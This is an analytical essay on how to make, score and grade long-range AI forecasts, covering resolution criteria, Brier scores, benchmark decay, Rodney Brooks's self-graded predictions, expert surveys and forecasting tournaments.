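It is also unclear whether a dexterous robot launched in June 2036 would count against Brooks, because he says his predictions run to 1 January 2036 but writes "beyond 2036" in this one. The rewritten version can cover robots on sale on 1 January 2036, which would settle the date and define "deployable" as on sale.

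The forecaster then names a source for the result and a fallback in case that source doesn't exist. Here the source could be an independent laboratory, and the fallback could be three named judges who watch unedited video. If the judges can't decide, the prediction should be void rather than correct, since otherwise a sceptic would win whenever nobody ran the test. Finally, the forecaster gives a probability. Brooks gives none, so the 80% here is an illustration.

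> There is an 80% chance that no robot on sale to US businesses on 1 January 2036 can do 15 of 20 tasks drawn at random from the published list. To count, a robot must work without remote control and take at most three times as long as the median adult. Results published by an independent laboratory by 30 June 2036 will decide whether the prediction was right. If there are none, the three named judges will decide from unedited video. If the judges cannot decide, the prediction is void.

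This version is much longer than Brooks's sentence and covers less. A robot might pass the test and still be too clumsy for most kitchens, in which case Brooks would be judged wrong under the new wording even though he was right in substance. Muehlhauser warns that such rewriting can take a lot of skill and effort. He thinks a forecaster may sometimes reasonably publish the vague version instead, knowing that nobody may ever be able to judge it.

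### Scores and baselines

Once predictions have probabilities and clear outcomes, the usual way to score them is a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The Brier score of a single prediction is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all predictions, and lower is better.

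| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the gap between p and o encourages forecasters to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they claim to be certain it will happen, they expect 0.30, which is worse. If the score were the gap without the square, they would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so exaggerating would improve their expected score. A rule under which people do best by stating what they believe is called a proper scoring rule. Muehlhauser found that some studies that planned to check their forecasts had not used one.

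A good Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone can predict that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, but someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything useful.

We can tell whether a forecaster has added anything by comparing their score with that of a simple method on the same questions. Tetlock made this comparison in Expert Political Judgment, his study of political and economic experts that preceded the Good Judgment Project. Some questions asked whether a country's defence spending, as a share of its total spending, would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years. With three fixed answers, a random guess is right a third of the time. Muehlhauser also suggests comparing forecasts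 with a poll of educated people taken when the forecast is made, or with a straight-line extension of the past trend.

For AI, extending the trend is the natural baseline. Suppose the trend gives a 90% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, a forecaster gives 70%, and AI reaches it. The forecaster's score of 0.09 looks good alone, but the trend scored 0.01. Over many questions, the forecaster's improvement on the baseline is

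1 − (forecaster's average score) / (baseline's average score).

An average of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.20 is a 25% improvement. A negative result means the forecaster would have done better by copying the baseline.

But using a trend as a baseline requires choosing where it starts. Judged by the November figure, Cotra's forecast of task length for the end of 2026 was more accurate than extrapolating the trend since 2019, but less accurate than extrapolating the faster trend since 2023. Anyone who picks the baseline afterwards can make the forecaster look good or bad, so the forecaster should write down the baseline's starting date and growth rate with the prediction.

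### Twenty predictions about one future

A forecaster who publishes many predictions about 2036 seems to give readers many chances to check them. Suppose the forecaster gives each of twenty predictions a 70% probability, and only eight come true. If the probabilities were right and the predictions were independent, we would expect fourteen to come true, give or take about two. Eight would then be strong evidence that the forecaster was overconfident.

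Predictions about AI are seldom independent. If spending on chips collapses in 2029, AI may be worse than expected at coding, science and office work all at once, and a forecaster who had expected steady progress would miss on all of them for the same reason. When n predictions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much weight as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n independent results the variance is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one result, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For twenty predictions with an average correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 20/6.7, or about three. The number that come true would then typically differ from fourteen by about five, and eight would be only mildly surprising.

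Adding more predictions hardly helps when their outcomes are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand predictions give only about as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, because the equivalent number of independent predictions can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody can measure the true correlation from a single future. But it seems modest for twenty predictions that all depend on how quickly AI improves. If one person expects fast progress on every question and another expects slow progress on every question, they are close to making a single bet on the speed of progress.

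Forecasters can lower the correlation by covering different subjects. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty predictions provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones. Forecasters can also make predictions conditional on the shared cause, such as what AI will be able to do if training compute grows less than a thousandfold by 2036. This separates errors about spending from errors about what that spending achieves, but the prediction is void if compute grows a thousandfold or more.

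### When the measure dies first

Scientists can check a ten-year forecast of carbon dioxide levels using the same unit and kind of instrument throughout. AI benchmarks rarely last ten years, and one may become useless well before the best score reaches 100%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* used SWE-bench Verified for one of its predictions. The benchmark's problems are reported faults in publicly available software, and automatic tests check the AI's repairs. OpenAI created it in August 2024, when software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

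OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the claim in its title. First, many of the problems are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test, for example, required a function whose name the instructions never mentioned. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. Second, models had seen some of the answers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of the problems or their solutions from memory.

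Suppose someone had predicted in 2024 that AI would score 95% on this benchmark by 2030. A model could now reach 95% only by meeting requirements that the instructions leave out, which is easiest if it has memorised the solutions. The prediction is still precise, but whether it came true would tell us little about how well AI can program.

Naming a fallback benchmark would not have helped for long. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and the best score on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, less than five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro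 from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for 484 of the 500 problems. In February 2026, Epoch significantly upgraded the software that runs the models, so scores from before and after the upgrade are not strictly comparable.

Predictions about ARC-AGI-3 are difficult to check because one model can have two very different scores. The benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, which players must work out by trial and error. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this took a special setup. On the standard setup,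 the same model scored 70.3%. A prediction made in March that some model would reach 90% by the end of the year is therefore true on one setup and false on the other.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the standard and adapted setups using an earlier version of the model, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. The score also depends on effort, and was 38.6% on the standard setup at medium effort. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one is closer to what a customer can get from the model. A resolution criterion has to name the setup and the level of effort, and ideally a limit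 on cost.

Retired benchmarks also bias the record, because benchmarks tend to be retired when AI improves on them quickly. Suppose a sceptic predicts that AI will score below 90% on each of ten benchmarks in 2036. By 2030, AI is close to 90% on six of them, which their makers have stopped running, and still scores poorly on the other four. If the sceptic treats the six as void and AI stays below 90% on the other four, the record in 2036 will show four correct predictions out of four. The forecaster should decide in advance how to score a prediction if its benchmark closes, for example by counting a threshold as passed if the best score was within five points of it and still rising.

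### Judges, real-world effects and earlier dates

Human judges can replace a benchmark that no longer works. In a footnote to his review, published by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser describes how to turn almost any vague forecast into a precise one. The forecaster writes down the vague claim, gives examples of what would and wouldn't satisfy it, and names the people who will judge whether it came true. The prediction is then about what those people will conclude.

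A Metaculus question about cold fusion asked whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that its device gave out substantial excess heat. Huw Price and Carl Shulman were to settle it, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote.

That arrangement had to last for only a few years. If each judge has a 5% chance a year of dying, losing interest or otherwise becoming unavailable, each has about a 60% chance of still being there after ten years. A panel of three would have only a 21% chance of keeping all its members and a 94% chance of keeping at least one, so the forecaster should say who appoints replacements. Judges may also change their standards over ten years as they get used to better AI, and they disagree even on technical questions. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Pro, a researcher working with AI agents counted 200 of the 731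 public tasks as broken, while a group of software engineers counted 249.

Judges are also expensive. OpenAI points to its GDPval benchmark as a way to avoid leaked answers and faulty automatic tests, because professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI admits this takes a lot of resources, and a forecaster working alone could hardly afford to do it every year until 2036.

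Another solution is to define the prediction by what AI does in the world. A proof of a famous open conjecture is a good example, because no model can have memorised the answer and mathematicians will check the proof whether or not a forecaster asks them to. Employment, sales and prices can also work, since governments and companies have their own reasons to keep measuring them for decades.

The disadvantage is that such effects depend on more than what AI can do. In 2018 Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share hit a record 10.5% in one quarter of 2025 as buyers hurried to use an expiring subsidy, and then fell, although the cars had not become worse. He also expected private companies to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in that business, Blue Origin, paused its flights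 for two years to concentrate on the Moon.

A technology's effects can also come long after it works. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, in 1996, because the old one would run out of addresses. According to Brooks, 99% of traffic still used the old system in 2014. Anyone who judged whether IPv6 worked by its share of traffic would still have been badly wrong that year. Similarly, a low share of automated jobs in 2036 might mean that AI can't do them, or that employers, unions or regulators haven't let it, so it is safest to predict ability and use separately.

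Forecasters can also add predictions that fall due sooner. For Expert Political Judgment, Tetlock asked experts for forecasts over 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 years. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so the results he called long-term mostly covered three to five years.

Early predictions are most useful if they depend on the same view of the future as the ten-year one. In the robot hands example, the forecaster gives a 20% chance that some robot will manage 15 tasks by January 2036, and might add predictions with lower thresholds for the ends of 2027, 2029 and 2031. Suppose the chance that some robot manages eight tasks by the end of 2031 is 60% if the 2036 threshold will be met, and 10% if it won't. The 20% forecast would then rise to 60% if a robot manages eight tasks by that date, and drop to 10% if none does. Either change would be large,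 and would come more than four years before the ten-year prediction is due.

The 60% and 10% are judgements, and a poor choice would make the early result misleading. Skill at forecasting one year ahead may also not carry over to ten. But each early date lets the forecaster check whether the measure still works. If it is failing, someone, ideally with no stake in the prediction, can run the old and new benchmarks side by side for a year and find what score on the new one matches the original threshold.

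### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95, and few people have scored their own technology predictions as persistently. He wanted readers to be able to hold him responsible for his predictions, and he thought other commentators on AI had avoided this.

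Brooks dates his predictions with three labels. "NET 2028" means the event will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means it will happen by then, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which give a window. As the dates pass, Brooks colours each prediction to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, though they were a little too optimistic overall.

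He tried to be precise but admitted that complete precision was almost impossible. Shortly before, he had said on Twitter that people first reached the Moon without machine learning. Someone replied that a statistical method used to track the spacecraft counted as machine learning, so he expected similar arguments over his predictions.

Brooks's careful definitions have lasted. In 2018 he defined a flying car as something that can go anywhere a car can, and that a person without a pilot's licence can take on a hundred-mile trip, mostly by air, after a few hours of training. Companies now use the term for electric helicopters without wheels, which plainly don't meet his definition. He didn't define "driverless" as carefully. Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, but people sometimes give them instructions remotely. In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like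 this, which look like what he predicted but rely on hidden human help.

The AI predictions have the same weakness. Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He named no judge except himself, and he counts the prediction as fulfilled by large language models. They were certainly the next big thing, but he also writes that they are built on deep networks, so a stricter judge could say that nothing beyond deep learning has arrived yet.

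A "no earlier than" (NET) date is easy to satisfy. Brooks marks "NET 2019" as accurate if the event didn't happen in 2018 or earlier, so the prediction would count as a success even if the event happened in 2060. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he says he now thinks his dates for people living on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as not wrong because he phrased them as "no earlier than". Because he gave no probabilities, he can't calculate a Brier score, and readers can't tell which predictions he was nearly sure of.

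In that July 2026 post, Brooks also settled seven predictions early. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028. He marked it accurate even after relaxing the definition to include taxis with remote helpers, which made the prediction easier to disprove. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027. His reasoning is sound, but 2028 is still more than a year away, so a probability of 99% would have been more accurate than a final mark.

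The original post is still online, so readers can check his copies against it. The original gives a date of no earlier than 2022 for the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city, but the table in the July post gives 2021, presumably because of a copying error.

Nineteen of Brooks's 2018 predictions remain open, and none has a date before 2030. His five newer predictions fall due in January 2036 and cover quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of artificial neuron, and large language models. In these he says what will or won't happen during the decade but gives no separate dates, which makes them harder to check than the earlier list. He predicts that language models able to explain which data led to their outputs will be "key" to deployments that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid. In his first review, he cited the links that Google's Gemini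 gives to its sources and the rapid improvement of coding assistants as early support for this prediction, but did not mention anything that would count against it.

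## How accurate have long-range AI forecasts been?

Long-range AI forecasts have often been badly wrong, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. In 1957 one of the founders of the field expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2016 machine learning researchers expected AI to need more than thirty years to match the best students in a university mathematics contest, and it took nine. Few forecasters grade their own forecasts every year, as Brooks does. Most of the record comes from people who later graded someone else's forecasts, so the record depends on which forecasts they found and how strictly they graded them.

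### Forecasts by individuals

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and Deep Blue won its match against the world chess champion in 1997. Both took about four times as long as Simon had allowed. People still cite his forecast largely because it failed, so it is weak evidence about what his colleagues expected.

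*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had found in a systematic search of the literature since the 1950s. Of these, 95 included a date for AI with human-level abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala converted each of the 95 to a single median date. Experts contradicted one another widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction in every group was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

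A forecast can resemble earlier failed ones and still be right. In 2012, a forecast of 15 to 25 years meant 2027 to 2037, which many forecasters now find reasonable. If human-level AI arrives, people who always predicted it in twenty years will have been right once, by luck. The collection is therefore good evidence that experts had no special skill at predicting when human-level AI would arrive, but it can't show which of the dates that haven't yet passed were bad predictions.

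Armstrong also organised gradings of Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil had already graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong's volunteers, recruited on LessWrong, found roughly as many right as wrong. In 2020 another 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 and judged just over half plainly false and about a quarter true or partly true. One failed prediction was that displays built into glasses and contact lenses would be a routine way to use computers and talk to other people.

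Kurzweil's predictions were about half as accurate over twenty years as over ten. His ten-year record is respectable for such specific predictions, though the scores he gave himself differ from the volunteers' scores by as much as the ten-year and twenty-year results differ from each other.

### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, avoided the problem of choosing famous forecasters by surveying a whole research community. They emailed 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about AI would not be more likely to answer.

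Respondents came from much the same regions as non-respondents, but they were less cited and had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. This probably didn't matter much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates people gave. The dates did differ by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74.

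Most respondents were experts in building AI, which doesn't make them experts in forecasting it. A third had thought little or very little about when human-level AI might arrive.

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about 32 narrower milestones, each of which drew answers from between 24 and 52 people. Some people estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within ten years and by two later dates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three numbers and averaged the curves.

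The ten years ended in June 2026. The table compares the combined median dates for some of the main milestones with what AI had done by December.

| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Done in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2022 | Not clearly shown |
| Beat the best players at the video game StarCraft 2 | 2022 | Not clearly shown |
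| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Done in 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2024 | Done in 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not clearly shown |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | Done in 2023 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | Not clearly shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Done in 2025 |
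| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Largely done in 2026 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | Not done |

The dates up to 2023 come from judges' verdicts reported in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The Putnam date is based on DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student scored 90. For journal-quality theorems, the evidence is the batch of major open problems that OpenAI's model solved in October 2026. The survey also requires AI to think of the theorems itself, but people chose OpenAI's problems, so a strict judge might not accept this result as meeting the survey's definition.

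The largest errors were in mathematics, where AI reached two milestones 25 and 33 years before their median forecast dates. Errors in the other direction are smaller so far but still growing. Laundry folding, for example, is already four years past its median date. Companies have shown many robots folding clothes, but Brooks complains that they control the robots' hands remotely during in-person demonstrations, which is a reason not to count a video as reaching the milestone.

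Forecasts about games are harder to judge. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat more than 99% of active StarCraft players, but nobody showed it beating the very best at least half the time, and researchers then largely moved on to other problems. Today a well-funded laboratory could probably reach that level within a year, which is enough to meet the survey's definition of "feasible". This definition makes forecasts depend less on what companies find worth doing, but graders have to guess whether a laboratory could do something that none has demonstrated.

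### Grading the milestones

Levermore (2023) graded the survey earlier, in February 2023, using the answers from people who had given dates for 10%, 50% and 90% chances. He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, while the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. The score worsened to 0.27 when he made every forecast 1.5 times slower, and to 0.29 when he made every forecast 1.5 times faster.

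Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, which gave a worse score of 0.31. The respondents therefore seemed to have some idea of which tasks AI would manage first, although he tried only one shuffle. The 0.21 is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only that ten milestones would happen, and not which ones, could have scored 0.215 by giving each a 31% chance.

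According to the medians that Levermore lists, the respondents were at least 90% sure that nine of the milestones would be feasible within the full ten years, by mid-2026. Four of them clearly were: poker, sorting long lists, answering factual questions, and grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects. The other five are doubtful: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry, and handling a bank's phone calls as well as a person. The respondents gave four other milestones a chance of 10% or less, and two of those, the Putnam contest and journal-quality theorems, happened.

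Levermore's method rounds each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%. The resulting ten-year score depends heavily on whether the five doubtful milestones count as feasible. It is about 0.20 if all five do, which is somewhat better than answering 50% to everything, and 0.33 if none do, which is considerably worse. Determining how well the respondents did therefore requires judging what a laboratory could have done if it had tried.

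### What the 2022 repeat revealed

When Alexander first compared the dates forecast in 2016 with events, he found the accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, the respondents had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Those who gave dates also expected AI to write good school essays in 2023, the year the judges said it did, but the combined median for both kinds of question was 2026.

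Alexander found a stronger reason for doubt in a repeat of the survey. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences between June and August that year and received 738 responses, or 17%. Almost all the questions were identical to the earlier ones. The new respondents predicted that AI would write good school essays in 2025, three years away. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five milestones that the respondents had placed four to ten years away.

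Respondents to the 2022 survey also gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for AI winning at poker was 2027. Some respondents may have thought they had misread a question about such an old achievement. That wouldn't explain their answers about the ChatGPT milestones, which were about as inaccurate even though those milestones were still unmet during the survey.

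Alexander suggests that many respondents were picking a number of years that sounded right for the difficulty of the task. Someone who says "about six years" whenever a task sounds moderately hard will name 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although the person reasoned the same way both times. Across the 32 milestones, the median date moved three years later in the six years between surveys. It would have stayed the same if respondents had kept to the same dates, and moved six years later if they had kept to the same number of years ahead.

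In 2022 the correlation between how soon people expected AI to do each task and how soon it did was only 0.1 to 0.2. The 2016 respondents' successes therefore aren't evidence of a method that would work again, though the respondents may still have known something.

The 2022 forecasts have proved more accurate than Alexander could have known when he wrote. The 2022 respondents forecast 2027 for the Putnam contest, down from about 2050 in the 2016 survey, and 2037 for journal-quality theorems. They missed by two and eleven years, while the 2016 group missed by 25 and 33. How accurate each group seemed depended on the year in which someone graded its forecasts.

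### How the wording changed the answers

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined median was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, although the two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

Forecasts also depended on whether people were asked for a date or a probability. People asked for the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years away. Those asked for the chance of it within 40 years gave a median of 30%, when a consistent answer would have been 50%. After adjusting for region and seniority, people asked for dates expected human-level AI about 29% sooner. The same thing happened with AI producing a pop song good enough for the US Top 40, which had a median date ten years away but only a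 27.5% chance within ten years. The effect was less consistent across the narrow milestones. Of the ten that Levermore checked, asking for probabilities gave later forecasts in five, the same in three and earlier in two.

Grace and colleagues could not tell which wording gives better forecasts, so they averaged the two. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves also require judgement, and a single headline date shows none of these choices.

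Comparing surveys over time is safer when the wording stays the same. The median date for human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and had barely moved, to 2059, by 2022, despite six years of rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues note that it then dropped twelve years, to 2047, in 2023, after ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an odder result from a differently worded 2019 survey. People who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, while people new to the survey said 2060.

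### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys take a few minutes, so forecasts might improve if people with proven forecasting skill had months to work on them. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, argued with people who disagreed, and revised their answers. The organisers paid for good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

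Superforecasters and AI experts ended up disagreeing widely about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave a little under 50%. None of these forecasts has reached its deadline yet.

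In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the first accuracy results. Four of the questions about AI had come due by mid-2025. Three were about the best score on a benchmark: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in July 2025.

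| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad medal was 2035, compared with 2030 for the experts. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was a reasonable forecast, so the headline of a Vox article, *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), was too harsh on them when it ended "They were all wrong." The four results also largely share one cause, the improvement of language models, so they amount to little more than one or two independent tests.

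Across all the subjects in the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both expected too much progress in some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen made with renewable power. The superforecasters' usual caution about change seems to have made them less accurate on AI in particular. These results also cover only three years, and people who were more accurate on these near-term questions did not hold noticeably different views about the risk of extinction.

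### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with 339 experts and includes superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Todd, who took part in the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts, including those of AI company leaders, with what happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

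According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd himself predicted faster progress than most on the panel, but often still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on a programming contest benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early.

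Forecasts of famous mathematical results were worse. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, in September 2026. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem comparable in standing to a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

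Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold on every question. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR measured 3.1 hours in May, before the panel had finished answering, so all three groups made almost the same mistake of forecasting little or no growth over the rest of the year.

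Not all forecasts were too low. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion, which now looks too high.

The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence registered one-year forecasts for 2025 in December 2024, and found a year later that they had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a wider set of forecasts for the same year and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

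By 2026, most errors in forecasting AI's abilities were again underestimates. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews a forecast that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. That forecast had probably failed by June, when Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours.

Todd's evidence is strong for those 18 months, but it covers a period when progress sped up. He attributes his own errors to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between it and the older one. If progress had returned to the old rate, the superforecasters would probably have ranked first and the company leaders last.

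### Forecasts outside AI

Few AI forecasts of ten years or more have been graded, so it helps to look at other subjects. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American policy research group, listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel of experts had judged fewer than half of these forecasts to have come true in time. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, but the rate in every other field was below 50%.

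If "very likely" means a probability of 80% or 90%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated on computers and badly overconfident about everything else. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends in the cost and power of computing, which continued for more than three decades. Forecasts of AI made in the 1950s and 1960s were wrong despite the same trends. Knowing that computers would be far cheaper by 2000 helped people foresee home computers and mobile phones, but they still didn't know how much computing power a machine would need to hold a conversation.

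*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) tested whether experts can forecast politics further ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists to estimate the chance that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both kinds of event are rare and usually develop slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than most political events.

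The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons, even at long range, but had no advantage on borders over short or long periods. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the forecast period lengthened. A plausible reason is that a weapons programme needs facilities, materials and years of work that specialists can follow, while a border may change because a government suddenly collapses.

This modestly supports listening to subject experts about AI, as does the experts' advantage over superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. But Tetlock chose his questions because their answers change slowly. The share of countries with nuclear weapons moved by a few percentage points in 25 years, while AI scores on some tests rose from 1% to 94% in two or three years.

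### Is the record of futurists good or bad?

Muehlhauser could not say how good long-range forecasts are because of obstacles such as vague wording and missing probabilities. Karnofsky and Dan Luu, a software engineer and essayist, both tried to judge long-range forecasts anyway in 2022 and came to opposite conclusions.

Karnofsky wanted to know whether a bad record was a good reason to ignore forecasts about AI. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, not for their accuracy. Arb searched the writers' non-fiction and interviews for predictions, graded them, and rated their difficulty. Of the predictions it could grade as right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke got somewhat under half right and Heinlein about a third. In *The Track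 Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, Karnofsky concluded that this record doesn't prove that all long-range forecasts are hopeless, though he didn't claim that the writers were reliable.

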